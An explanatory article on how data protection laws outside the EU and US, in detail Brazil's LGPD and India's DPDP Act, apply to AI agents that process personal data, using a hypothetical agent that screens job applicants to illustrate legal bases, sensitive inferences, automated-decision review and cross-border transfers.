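# How data protection laws outside the EU and the US constrain autonomous AI agents

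## How AI agents use personal data, and the legal terms involved

Data protection laws govern how organisations collect, use, store and pass on information about identifiable people. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as email, browsers, databases and payment services. When an agent handles information about people, the country's general data protection law usually applies, although most of these laws predate the wide use of such agents. This is broadly the case in Brazil, India, South Korea, China, Japan, Singapore, Hong Kong, the United Kingdom, Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own legislation, is unusual in having a data protection rule for autonomous systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists several problems with applying older laws to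 agents. It can be unclear who is responsible for the data when several agents and services share a task, what justifies keeping a memory for no particular purpose, and how a person can get data deleted from that memory.

Sweden enacted the first national data privacy law in 1973, and by March 2025, 172 countries had one, according to Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*. The first internationally agreed principles were in the *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980), issued by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. The recommendation is not binding, but its eight principles, which include limits on collection, a stated purpose and accountability, recur in national laws. The EU adopted a binding directive in 1995 and replaced it with the General Data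 Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and became the usual template elsewhere. Kenya's Act of 2019 closely resembles it, according to Boshe and Goberna Caride, in *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order*. However, similar wording has not produced the same rules. Saliou (2021), in *The European model*, observes that some countries adopted only parts of the GDPR, that courts and regulators interpret shared terms such as "legitimate interest" differently, and that many authorities and companies lack the means to carry out their duties. Boshe and Goberna Caride also point to legal culture, noting that the African Union's human rights charter contains no right to privacy and gives family and community a larger role in individual rights. A clause copied from the GDPR is therefore weak evidence of how a regulator in Kenya or Brazil will apply it.

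### What an agent does with personal data

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes how an agent could arrange an employee's business trip. A person can give the agent the goal, or the agent can start by itself after detecting the trip in the employee's calendar. The language model splits the goal into subtasks and selects a tool for each. The agent then checks hotel sites, exchange rates, the state of the transport routes and perhaps the news. It combines the results, compares the options, buys tickets and sends the documents to the employee. It may also store notes for the next trip.

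A human assistant or a travel agency would use the same data in much the same way, and the AEPD recommends starting the legal analysis from that comparison. The difference an agent makes depends on how the organisation sets it up.

An agent with access to a mailbox, meeting notes or a customer database can read personal data, including data about people who have nothing to do with the task. Its requests to outside services can also carry personal data out of the organisation. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) treats each request as a partial output, which the user and the organisation may not see because it is not part of the final result.

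The other is memory. A language model has none of its own, so developers add storage. Short-term memory covers a single run of the agent. Long-term memory lasts across tasks and can hold records of earlier cases, instructions the agent has refined from experience, and facts about a person that build up into a profile. Logs are separate from both and record what the agent read and did. An organisation needs them to find errors and prove what happened, but they are another store of personal data. When one agent serves several departments, its logs can combine information that the departments would otherwise keep separate.

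*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides this process into seven states of information: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. It describes traditional data governance as dealing with collected information. The division has no legal status, but it is useful because the legal question can change from one state to the next. For example, an employer may lawfully hold a CV but have no right to keep what an agent inferred from it.

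An ordinary chatbot mainly produces text in answer to what a user types, whereas an agent can fetch further data and then send an email or make a payment. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD (2026), considers agents generally riskier for this reason, pointing to their wide default access to files, emails and account credentials. In practice, the boundary is blurred. Many chatbots now have memory, and the UK regulator, the ICO, found companies calling chatbots "AI agents" even when they had no external tools.

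The contrast with a fixed scoring program matters more for the law. A program that ranks loan applicants by income, debts and payment history uses the same fields every time, so its operator can list them in advance. An agent can take a different route on each run. The AEPD notes that a small variation, even a delayed reply from an outside service, can change the whole plan unless the organisation controls the sources, tools and memory. Yet much of data protection law concerns what an organisation must do beforehand. The law firm Bristows asks how an organisation can inform people, choose a legal ground or assess the risks when it has left the details to the agent, and answers that there may have to be limits on what the agent may do.

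### The legal terms

The OECD defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual. This includes a name on a CV, and also a note an AI agent writes that an applicant changes jobs often, as long as someone can tell which applicant the note is about.

The controller is whoever decides why and how personal data is used. The equivalent term is data fiduciary in India, data user in Hong Kong and personal information handler in China. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. A single agent task can involve parties in several roles. On the AEPD's analysis, a service that supplies exchange rates and learns nothing about a traveller has no role under data protection law. An outside company whose language model receives the traveller's details as part of the task is a processor. A car rental agency that supplies an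 employee's billing records is a controller in its own right. The model company's status as a processor is less certain if it also uses the text to train its own products, because the original controller never set that purpose.

Most of these laws require a legal basis, meaning a ground that the law accepts for using personal data. Consent is the best known. Others include the performance of a contract and the controller's legitimate interest, which under the GDPR requires a clearly identified interest, a real need for the data, and a check that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it. The accepted grounds vary a good deal between laws. According to Shivhare (2025), of the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, many Asia-Pacific jurisdictions rely heavily on consent. An earlier study by the forum found 26 alternatives to consent across 14 jurisdictions in the region, but organisations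 often found them hard to use. Relying on consent is a problem for agents, because a person can hardly give informed consent to a use that nobody has yet planned.

Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation may not collect data for one stated purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. The OECD's version requires the controller to state the purpose by the time of collection, and allows other uses only with the person's consent or by authority of law. Open-ended instructions to an agent make this rule harder to apply. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that it becomes difficult to specify in advance what data an agent will process, or for what purpose. An organisation can respond by stating a purpose broad enough to cover everything, a practice the ICO lists among the new risks of agents.

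Data minimisation, the companion rule, allows a controller to collect and use only the data needed for the purpose. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the whole list, including the names of all the other guests, or it could get the same answer with far less data by asking the organiser about that one employee. Some of the people the ICO interviewed argued that an agent with more context learns faster and gives better results, and that tight restrictions would significantly limit what it can do. The ICO's position is that possible future usefulness does not justify access.

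Sensitive data is personal data subject to stricter rules, such as data about health, biometrics or religion. The list of categories varies by country, and India's Act has no such list. Agents complicate the category because they can produce sensitive data as well as receive it. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that an agent may infer sensitive facts and use them in a decision even when the agent's purpose is unrelated to them.

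A solely automated decision is a decision about a person made without meaningful human involvement. Laws on such decisions generally cover those with serious consequences, such as the refusal of a loan or a job. An agent that picks out industry events and sends summaries to interested staff also acts automatically, but the AEPD does not regard this as the kind of decision the GDPR restricts. In countries that grant an automated decision right, a person may be able to refuse such a decision, contest it, have it explained or have it reviewed, but few laws offer all four. How much a human must do for the involvement to count as meaningful is still disputed. One way to involve a human is to require human approval, a point at which the agent must stop until a person permits its next action. For example, a company might let an agent make purchases up to a certain sum and require approval for larger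 ones.

An impact assessment is a written analysis of the risks to individuals, made before a risky use of personal data begins. It can describe what a scoring program will actually do, but for an agent it has to describe a range of things the agent might do. The value of an agent's assessment therefore depends largely on how firmly the organisation has restricted the agent's tools and access.

### Who is responsible for what an agent does

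An agent has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, owe a duty or pay a fine. The duties fall instead on the people and organisations behind it. The PCPD states that agents "are not legal persons" and that organisations remain accountable as data users. The ICO agrees, and expects that some organisations will try to blame the agent for errors. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority holds the deploying organisation fully accountable. The ICO concedes that developers and deployers do not fully control how an agent behaves. It is still reasonable to hold them responsible, because they control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

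It is harder to say which organisation is responsible. The deployer uses the agent for its own purposes and sets its task. The developer designed the functions and safeguards, and can correct a fault for every customer at once. Bristows observes that European authorities and courts tend to place responsibility on the party best able to protect individuals, which would often be the developer. But the GDPR regulates the use of personal data, not the making of tools, which weighs against holding the developer responsible. The firm suggests joint responsibility as a possible solution, and notes that it avoids having to answer the question. An employer that connects an agent to its own mailbox and sets it a hiring task is almost certainly responsible, and the doubt is mostly about whether the developer shares that responsibility.

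Data protection laws often exempt what a person does for purely personal or household purposes. Someone whose agent books a dinner with friends will usually have none of a controller's duties, even though the agent uses the friends' names and telephone numbers. The exemption does not normally extend to the company that supplies the agent and stores the data. It also stops applying when the use is no longer personal, for instance when a landlord uses the same agent to vet tenants. The PCPD also addresses five of its nine recommendations to individual users, covering collection, accuracy, retention, new purposes and security.

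### The hiring example

The workplace uses that the ICO describes include recruitment, where early agents filter applicants, hold first interviews by chatbot and send feedback. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one post. It gives an agent the job description, access to several company systems and the instruction to find the best candidates. Before the agent starts, the employer has to establish whether the law requires an impact assessment. The agent then takes six steps.

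1. It reads the CVs and a company mailbox. The applicants sent their CVs for this purpose, but the mailbox also contains messages from referees, colleagues and strangers. What is the legal basis for reading each of these, and does the agent need all of it?

2. It searches the web and an old customer database for each applicant. Some applicants once bought something from the company and gave their details for that reason. Does purpose limitation allow the employer to use a sales record in hiring, and may it freely use whatever an applicant has made public online? A search can also return a different person of the same name, which raises the question of who must check the result.

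3. It infers that one applicant has a chronic illness, from a gap in the CV and a post in a patients' forum. The applicant never told the employer. Does a guess about health count as sensitive data, and does it matter whether the guess is right?

4. It keeps notes on the applicants in long-term memory for later vacancies. Is a future vacancy a new purpose? How long may the notes remain, and can an applicant see them, correct them or have them erased?

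5. It rejects 380 people, and no human looks at their applications. These are solely automated decisions in the plainest sense. Does the law forbid them, permit them with safeguards or say nothing about them, and what can a rejected applicant demand?

6. It sends the text of the applications to a language model hosted abroad. In practice this happens throughout the task, since the model does the planning and the reading. Under what conditions may the data leave the country, and is the company that runs the model a processor or a controller?

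## Brazil: a right to have automated decisions reviewed, but not by a human

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, dates from 2018. The Presidência da República's *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018) gives the current text alongside earlier wordings. The law applies to any use of personal data in Brazil, and to use abroad if the people concerned are in Brazil or the organisation collected the data there. An employer in Lisbon whose AI agent screens applicants in São Paulo must therefore comply.

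Under the LGPD, an organisation may leave a decision about a person to an agent without asking that person first. Afterwards the person can request a review and ask for the criteria behind the decision. The law does not require a human to carry out the review, although the version enacted in 2018 did.

### Which data an agent may use

Article 6 of the LGPD divides purpose limitation into two principles. The purpose principle requires purposes to be legitimate, specific, explicit and known to the person. The adequacy principle requires each use to fit those purposes in its context. Article 6 also requires data minimisation, which it calls "necessity". "Find the best candidates" may be a specific enough purpose, but it does not make it necessary for an agent to use every source it can open. The organisation must also be able to demonstrate that its safeguards work. An instruction to respect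 privacy would be poor evidence if the agent could still search the whole mailbox.

Each use also needs one of the ten legal bases in Article 7. A company's agent will usually have to rely on consent, a legal obligation, a contract or a legitimate interest. The other six bases cover public policy, studies by research bodies, the protection of life, health care, the exercise of rights in legal proceedings, and credit protection, which matters mainly to lenders.

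Consent will rarely cover an agent's unplanned steps, because Article 8 ties it to particular purposes and makes generic authorisations void. The legal obligation basis covers only what the obligation requires. The contract basis also covers preliminary steps the person has asked for, such as considering a job application, but only as far as the data is necessary.

Legitimate interest is the most flexible legal basis. Article 10 limits it to concrete situations, strictly necessary data and what the person can legitimately expect. An employer could meet these conditions by deciding beforehand which kinds of source the agent may consult and why. If the agent then consults a source the employer hadn't considered, nobody has weighed the employer's interest in using it against the applicant's interests, and the legal basis becomes doubtful.

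Public personal data is easier to reuse, but anyone who uses it must consider the purpose, good faith and public interest that justified making it available. An organisation does not need consent to use data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but its other duties still apply. A 2019 amendment allows organisations to use public data for new purposes if those purposes are legitimate and specific and the person keeps their rights.

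Article 11 sets much tighter rules for sensitive data, which includes health, biometric and genetic data, racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinion, trade union membership and sex life. An organisation must either get specific and separately highlighted consent or show that the use is indispensable for one of seven listed reasons. These include legal obligations, medical care and fraud prevention when people identify themselves to electronic systems, but not legitimate interest. The article also covers any processing that reveals sensitive data and could harm the person, which includes many of an agent's inferences.

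### What a person can demand under Article 20

Article 20 covers decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data that affect a person's interests, expressly including decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality. The GDPR sets a higher threshold, restricting only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In Brazil, an agent that labels an applicant unreliable may have made a reviewable decision even if the rejection comes later. The legal scholar Maranhão and a co-author argue more generally that Brazil's rules on automated decisions differ in design from the EU's, partly because the legislature chose to create a right to review.

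Article 20 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. It does not apply if a manager reads the applications and makes the choice, even if an agent prepared the summaries. It is less clear whether the article applies when a manager approves 380 rejections in a minute, and the LGPD has no definition that would settle the question.

The person has to ask for the review. Article 20 sets no deadline for it and does not suspend the decision in the meantime. It also does not specify who conducts the review, as Silva and Silva point out in *A visão dos tribunais sobre a revisão das decisões automatizadas*. An applicant who receives a standard rejection letter may not suspect that an agent wrote it. Article 9 does entitle people to clear information about the purpose and form of the processing, without which few would know they had a decision to contest.

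On request, the controller must also provide clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to commercial and industrial secrets. A company could withhold the exact weights in a scoring formula on this ground, but the exception does not help a company that cannot reconstruct what its agent did. To answer a request about an agent's decision, the company would need to have kept the agent's instructions, the sources it opened and the reasons it recorded for each person.

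If a controller withholds the information as secret, the national data protection agency (ANPD) may, but need not, audit the processing. This provision only lets it audit for discriminatory aspects. The ANPD could check whether an agent rejects older applicants more often, but not whether the agent confused two people with the same name. For that kind of error, the applicant would have to rely on the rights of access and correction in Article 18, or complain to the ANPD.

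### How the human reviewer disappeared

As passed in August 2018, the law gave people a right to have automated decisions reviewed "by a natural person". President Michel Temer removed those words in December 2018, before the law took effect. He did so through a provisional measure, a decree that has immediate force but needs Congress's approval to last. When Congress turned the measure into an ordinary law in 2019, it restored the requirement in a separate paragraph, which President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that July.

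According to the veto message, as published by LegisCompliance (2019), the government objected that human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of startups. It also expected the requirement to harm credit risk analysis and so reduce credit for consumers. Congress upheld the veto on 2 October 2019. *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD* (2019), a report by Serpro, the federal government's IT company, concluded that another machine could therefore carry out the review.

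The veto's argument was weaker than it looks, because the rejected paragraph left the details to the ANPD, which would have had to consider each organisation's nature and size, or the volume of its processing. The ANPD could probably have given a startup lighter duties than a bank. It may not have been able to exempt the startup altogether, because the paragraph also stated that a natural person "must" carry out the review.

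Sardinha warns that unfair and discriminatory decisions may persist without a human reviewer, but that requiring one may discourage digital businesses. Agents strengthen the first concern. Suppose an agent rejected someone because its notes contained a false statement. A second run that reads the same notes will probably repeat the mistake. If it reaches a different result, the difference may be due to chance rather than a correction of the mistake.

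Human review does not guarantee a fair decision. People can share an agent's bias or approve its decision unread, and a separate program might be better at noticing that two records belong to different people. The argument for a human is strongest when the dispute depends on something outside the records. An applicant who wants to explain a two-year gap in a CV needs a reviewer with the authority to accept the explanation. An employer may offer human review, but the LGPD does not require it.

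### The planned rules and the AI bill

The ANPD could settle much of this by regulation. It began a project on AI in May 2024 and opened a public consultation that November, asking among other things how to apply Article 20. In 2025 its staff expected to publish a guide late that year or early the next. They were still drafting it as of 30 June 2026, according to the agency's progress report, *Balanço Agenda Regulatória* (Machado and Vieira, 2026).

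The ANPD has since proposed to split the work. In a technical note, the ANPD (2026) narrowed the AI project to generative AI and gave automated decisions a project of their own. It named the assessment of workers by HR algorithms among the reasons, along with rulings by Brazil's higher courts in cases about ride-hailing apps. The ANPD's draft agenda for 2027–2028 contains four projects that bear on agents:

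| Project | Questions it would settle | Draft timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Rights of individuals | Procedures and deadlines for requests, including those under Article 20 | Final approval in the first half of 2027 |
| Impact assessments | Minimum content and method | Consultation in the first half of 2027, approval in the second |
| Generative AI | Use of legitimate interest, safeguards for sensitive data in training, transparency | Approval in the second half of 2028 |
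| Automated decisions | Fair procedure, criteria for requiring human intervention, duty to inform | Consultation in the second half of 2028, no date for approval |

On this timetable, a rule on human intervention would come in 2029 at the earliest. It could also face a legal challenge, since the ANPD would be reviving by regulation what the president vetoed and Congress declined to restore.

A new statute would avoid that problem. Bill PL 2338/2023, a general law on AI, passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version would give people affected by high-risk systems the right to get an explanation, contest a decision and have a human review it, though the right to human review would depend on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. It treats recruitment as high-risk. In the second half of 2026, the ANPD still referred to a "future"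 legal framework for AI.

### How the ANPD acts before a final penalty

The ANPD can enforce the LGPD without waiting for these rules. A law of 25 February 2026 confirmed its change from an authority to a regulatory agency with administrative and financial autonomy, although whether it has enough resources is a separate question. Its enforcement staff had already proposed AI and emerging technologies as one of four priorities for 2026–2027. The ANPD (2025) set a target of 20 enforcement activities on this theme, half of them by mid-2027, and another five on the reuse of data for incompatible purposes. Privacy Tools' *Map of Priority Themes of the ANPD (National Data Protection Authority)* reports that the agency published its list of priorities at the end of 2025.

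An activity can be the opening of a case, an important step within it or its closure, so a target of twenty activities could be met by acting on far fewer than twenty companies. According to the ANPD, its staff may start preventive proceedings only on the priority themes, but they may start proceedings to impose a penalty on any subject.

In preventive proceedings, the ANPD can order a company to stop or change its use of data before deciding on a penalty. Disobeying the order can lead directly to penalty proceedings. In the best-known example, from July 2024, the ANPD ordered Meta to stop training generative AI on its Brazilian users' personal data, with a daily fine of R$50,000 for non-compliance. It had found signs that Meta relied on an unsuitable legal basis, informed users poorly, made it hard to object and used children's data without adequate safeguards. At the end of August, it let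 Meta resume training on adults' data after the company promised clearer notices and an easier way to object, but it kept the ban on using children's data. The order forced changes within two months, while a final penalty might have taken years.

In January 2026 the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer secretariat told the social network X to prevent Grok, the chatbot on its platform, from producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. They found the company's response insufficient and issued orders in February.

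In May the government issued a general rule, Decree 12.976, which prohibits internet services from using AI to generate or alter intimate images of others. The services must also identify and block requests for such images. The ANPD says the duty falls on whoever controls the tool, because that company can build in the safeguards. By contrast, under the LGPD the deployer of an agent is the obvious controller, and the developer's responsibility is uncertain.

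Both cases involved products that millions of people could see. A hiring agent works inside one company, and the public sees little evidence of its mistakes. The ANPD would probably learn of them only through a complaint from an applicant or employee.

### The hiring example under the LGPD

The employer with 400 applicants has no clear duty to write an impact assessment before its agent starts. But the ANPD may order one under Article 38, and may request one under Article 10 when the employer relies on legitimate interest, so the employer would be wise to have one ready. The employer must keep records of its processing either way, and the agent's logs could supply much of the detail.

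The applicants sent their CVs to be considered, so the agent can read them under the contract basis, which includes preliminary steps at the person's request. Legitimate interest could cover a referee's letter in the mailbox, since it is relevant to an applicant. But messages from colleagues and strangers are not strictly necessary for the hiring decision, so the employer should give the agent a folder of application documents instead of the whole mailbox.

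The agent probably cannot lawfully use the old customer database, because people gave those details to buy something and would hardly expect them to affect a job application years later. Whether it can use web search results depends on what it finds. Using a professional profile that an applicant published to attract employers is close to the profile's original purpose, but using family photographs is not close to theirs. If the search returns information about someone else with the same name, the employer is responsible for the error, because Article 6 also requires accurate data.

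The inference about a chronic illness is the clearest breach. Article 11 applies because the agent has revealed health data that could lead the employer to reject the applicant. The employer has no specific consent, and none of the listed exceptions fits. Nor can the employer rely on the applicant having posted in a patients' forum, because the exception for data that people make public themselves is in Article 7, and Article 11 has no equivalent.

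The stricter rules are better read as also covering a wrong guess, because the harm to the applicant is the same. The text is less clear on this point, though, since a false statement arguably reveals nothing. A false guess would also breach the accuracy principle, and rejecting someone because of a supposed illness could breach the ban on unlawful discrimination. The ANPD's enforcement department has suggested a rule on inferring sensitive data, including by AI, but the draft agenda has no separate project for it.

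The LGPD sets no fixed retention period, but Articles 15 and 16 require the employer to delete the agent's notes once they have served their purpose, which happens when the post is filled. There are exceptions, such as a legal duty to keep the data. The employer may have good reason to keep a record of its decision in case of a lawsuit, but that would not justify leaving the notes in long-term memory for the agent to use again. Keeping applicants on file for later vacancies is a separate purpose, which the employer would have to disclose and which would need its own legal basis.

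An applicant can ask to see the notes, and the employer must respond within 15 days with a full statement that includes where the data came from and the criteria used. The applicant can also have errors corrected and unnecessary data deleted. If the employer has shared the notes with others, it must normally pass the correction on to them.

The 380 rejections are lawful in themselves, provided the data behind them was used lawfully. Article 20 covers them because they assess the applicants professionally and affect their interests. Each applicant may request a review and an explanation of the criteria. The employer may carry out the review by running the agent again or by using a different program. An applicant who is still dissatisfied can petition the ANPD or go to court, alone or as part of a collective action.

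Sending the applications to a model hosted abroad is an international transfer under Article 33. If the ANPD has not recognised the destination country's protection as adequate, the employer can use the standard contractual clauses that the ANPD approved in 2024. The law also permits transfers necessary for preliminary steps that the applicant requested, but this would not cover the unrelated emails. The model company is a processor while it follows the employer's instructions, and Article 39 requires the employer to check that it does. If the company trains its own models on the applications, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

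## India: strict consent rules and no right against automated decisions

India's new data protection law gives companies fewer grounds than Brazil's for using personal data, but leaves them freer in how they make decisions with it. The law accepts little besides consent, and gives people no right to refuse, contest or understand an automated decision. Parliament passed it in August 2023, and its main duties begin on 13 May 2027. The text of *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) on India Code, the government's legislation database, gives the start date of each part. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) added the details in its *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025). Neither text mentions AI agents.

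The Act covers digital personal data that an organisation processes in India. It applies to processing abroad only in connection with offering goods or services to people in India. A job vacancy is arguably neither, so an employer in Lisbon whose agent screens applicants in Mumbai may be outside the Act. The LGPD would bind the same employer if the applicants were in São Paulo.

### Why so much depends on consent

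Section 4 allows a data fiduciary, India's term for a controller, to use personal data only with consent or for one of the "certain legitimate uses" listed in section 7. Without consent, a company's use must be on that list, which is less flexible than the similarly named legitimate interest basis in Brazil and the EU. The list has no general entry for performing a contract.

Most of the nine entries concern the state, court orders, legally required disclosures, medical emergencies, epidemics and disasters. Only two are likely to help a company's agent. Section 7(a) covers data that people volunteer for a specified purpose, unless they indicate that they do not consent. In the Act's example, someone gives a property broker personal details for help finding a flat to rent. The broker may use the details for that search, but must stop when the client no longer wants help. Section 7(i) covers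 "the purposes of employment" and protecting an employer from loss, for instance through corporate espionage.

For anything else the company needs consent, which section 6 requires to be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous". The request must come with a notice that itemises the data and states the purpose, and people can read it in English or any language in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule. They can withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. In a dispute, the company has to prove that it gave the notice and obtained consent.

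Consent also covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose, even when the person has agreed to more. In the Act's example, a patient agrees to let a telemedicine app access their phone contacts, but the consent does not extend to the contacts because the app can provide telemedicine without them. A company therefore cannot deal with an agent's unpredictable steps by asking people to agree to everything in advance. Purpose limitation is also stricter than usual, because even a compatible new purpose must have fresh consent or be on the list.

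This causes difficulties when an agent turns out to need more data halfway through a task. Suppose a broker's agent is comparing car insurance for a customer who consented to the use of her address and vehicle details. One insurer's website asks for her accident history, which the broker has on file from an earlier claim. Although the agent could fetch the file in a second, the law requires it to stop while the broker sends the customer a notice and waits for her answer, unless she supplies the history herself for this purpose. This resembles human approval, except that the customer has to give the permission, not the broker's staff.

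The broker could avoid the interruption by working out beforehand what insurers usually ask for and including accident history in the first notice. This works for foreseeable needs, but it does not cover the other driver named in the accident file, who has no dealings with the broker and has not consented. The broker would have to give the agent a version of the file with that driver's details removed.

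### What the Act offers instead of an automated decision right

Like Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong, India has no right against automated decisions. The nearest substitute is section 8(3), which requires a data fiduciary to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use the data for a decision that affects the person. The duty applies whether a human or an agent decides, so a company cannot escape it by having a manager approve the result. Its wording is also stricter than that of the standards for state benefits in the Rules, which require only "reasonable efforts" at accuracy.

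However, section 8(3) covers the data an agent uses, not how the agent reasons from it. An employer breaches the section if its agent records a degree that an applicant doesn't have, but not if the agent reads her CV correctly and rejects her because it favours candidates from another city. An opinion, such as a note that an applicant is "unreliable", is also personal data, but it's hard to say what would make it accurate.

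The other substitute applies only to "significant" data fiduciaries, which the central government designates based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data and the risk to people's rights. They must carry out an impact assessment and an audit every year and report the significant findings to the Data Protection Board, the new regulator. They must also check that their "algorithmic software" is not likely to endanger people's rights.

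The algorithm check is narrower than it sounds. Rule 13 applies it to software for hosting, displaying, uploading, modifying, publishing, transmitting, storing, updating or sharing personal data. An agent does several of these things, but the list does not include evaluating people or making decisions about them. If the rule refers only to rights in the Act, those include no protection from automated decisions. The rule could cover an agent that leaks applicants' data or makes it impossible to delete, but it is much less clear that it would cover one that ranks applicants unfairly.

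Under section 11, a rejected applicant can still obtain a summary of the personal data an organisation is processing, an account of what it does with the data, and the names of the other organisations that have received it. Section 12 lets her have the data corrected, completed, updated or erased. She could use these rights to discover that an agent had confused her with someone else. But she cannot demand the reasons for the rejection or a human reviewer, and the employer does not have to reconsider her even if it corrects her data. The Rules also do not require the notice to disclose that an agent will make the decision.

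These rights also depend on the legal basis for processing. A person can request a summary only from an organisation to which she has given consent or volunteered data under section 7(a). Correction and erasure are narrower, covering only data whose processing she consented to in one of those ways. If an employer can rely on the employment entry in section 7(i) instead, the applicant has none of these rights. The applicant also never agreed to an agent's own inferences about her, so on a literal reading she cannot have them corrected under section 12. She would have to complain that the employer had no legal basis for the inferences or that they were inaccurate.

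### Public data and exempt organisations

The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else was legally required to publish. Its example is a blogger who reveals personal details on social media. Brazil restricts the reuse of such data, but in India an agent can collect the blogger's posts for any purpose that no other law forbids, and the blogger cannot use the Act to demand that they be corrected or erased.

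The exemption depends on who published the data. The Act still covers a photograph that a friend posted, a newspaper profile and a leaked customer list, however easy they are to find. An agent searching the web often cannot tell who decided to publish a page, so the deployer would do better to limit it to sources where this is clear, such as a person's own professional profile or an official company register. Whether the exemption extends to conclusions an agent draws from public posts is also doubtful. The blogger published the posts but not the conclusion, so the better reading is that the Act covers the agent's note about her.

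The Act constrains the state much less. The central government can exempt any state body from the whole Act on grounds such as state security or public order, and the government's own use of data it receives from an exempt body is also exempt. An AI agent that police use to combine records and look for suspects could fall under this exemption or a separate one for preventing and investigating offences, which removes most duties but keeps those on data security. State bodies also have no general duty to erase data.

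Section 17 also lets the government exempt classes of private companies, including startups, from the duties on notice, accuracy, erasure and access, and from the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries. A recruitment startup with this exemption would still need a legal basis for its agent's work, but job applicants would lose the main substitute for a right against automated decisions. Most duties also do not apply when a company in India processes data about people abroad under a contract with a foreign client. An Indian outsourcing firm could therefore run a hiring agent for a London employer with few obligations under Indian law, although UK law would still matter to the employer.

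### Could consent managers carry permissions for agents?

A consent manager is a registered company through which people can give, review and withdraw consent to many organisations from one place. In *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, Rijo (2026) explains that a consent manager owes its duties to the individual, whereas the consent pop-ups on European websites are run on behalf of the website. A consent manager must keep a record of consents, refusals and withdrawals for at least seven years, and it must not be able to read the data that passes through its platform. Applicants for registration must be Indian companies with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees.

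In an example from the Rules, one bank requests a customer's account statement through the platform, and the bank that holds the statement sends it once the customer consents. An agent could make the same kind of request. In the insurance case, the broker's agent would request the accident history through the consent manager and continue once the customer had answered on her phone. The platform must also make its records available to the customer in machine-readable form, which could help her keep track of what various agents have permission to use.

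This would make it faster to get consent mid-task, but the customer would still have to give it. A standing instruction to approve whatever an agent asks for would hardly be specific or informed. The platform also helps only if the deployer has joined it, and it covers permission to use data, not to spend money or send emails.

It is less certain whether people could have their own agent answer the requests. The Act lets consent managers act on a person's behalf but does not mention other software doing so. An agent that applied a person's precise choices, such as refusing all requests for health data, would be easier to defend than one that made its own judgment on each request. A consent manager might offer such a service, but it must not subcontract its duties and must avoid conflicts of interest with data fiduciaries. An AI company that wants users' data for its own products would therefore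 be a poor candidate for the role.

### The timetable and the empty Board

India is introducing the law in stages. The definitions and the provisions setting up the Board took effect on 13 November 2025, and registration of consent managers began a year later. People can use consent managers only from 13 May 2027, when the rules on consent, individual rights, companies' duties and penalties also take effect.

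In January 2026 MeitY proposed shortening this timetable for significant data fiduciaries, which would have to comply by 13 November 2026, according to the legal directory Chambers. In its statement of 14 November, as reported in IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026), the ministry still gave May 2027 for the duties of data fiduciaries and did not mention agents or an earlier date for significant data fiduciaries. A separate order clarifies data audits and consent for children and people with disabilities, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva reports that constitutional challenges to the law are pending before the Supreme Court.

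The Board has legally existed since November 2025 but has no members. The government advertised for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, and an official said it had not finalised the appointments as of 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Prospective consent managers can apply to the Board, but it therefore has nobody to approve them. Chaudhary (2026) points out in *India's Data Protection Board* that courts have meanwhile been referring litigants to it.

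Doubts about the Board's independence will remain even after its members are appointed. The Act describes the Board as independent, but the central government appoints its members for renewable two-year terms, and senior officials chair the committees that recommend them. Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, questions whether the Board will be independent in practice. The concern is greatest when a complaint is about a government body's agent, because members who want a second term need the government to reappoint them.

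The Board also has no express power to open an inquiry on its own initiative. It needs a complaint, a report of a data breach, a reference from a government or a court's direction. This is a serious weakness in the oversight of agents that work out of public view. Before complaining, a person must first use the company's own grievance procedure, which can take up to 90 days. The Board then has six months for its inquiry and may extend this by three months at a time. It can issue binding directions and impose penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees for the worst category of breach, but the money goes to the government, not the person harmed.

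### Is consent workable for AI?

The industry's best argument is that companies can't realistically get consent from people who never deal with them. An agent that reads a mailbox comes across the names of dozens of strangers, and contacting them to ask for consent would itself mean using their data. Companies can also argue that if an agent has to ask at every unplanned step, people will learn to agree without reading. A legitimate interest basis would at least let a company justify harmless uses that nobody would bother to authorise.

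On the other side, a legitimate interest basis lets the company that gains from using the data make the first judgement about whether the use is justified. Other countries can partly correct for this through rights over automated decisions and a regulator that starts its own investigations. India has neither, so weakening consent would remove the main control without replacing it. Asking for consent is also not always a burden, since an agent that works for a customer can usually ask that customer. A deployer that has to list the necessary data beforehand also has a good reason to restrict the agent's access.

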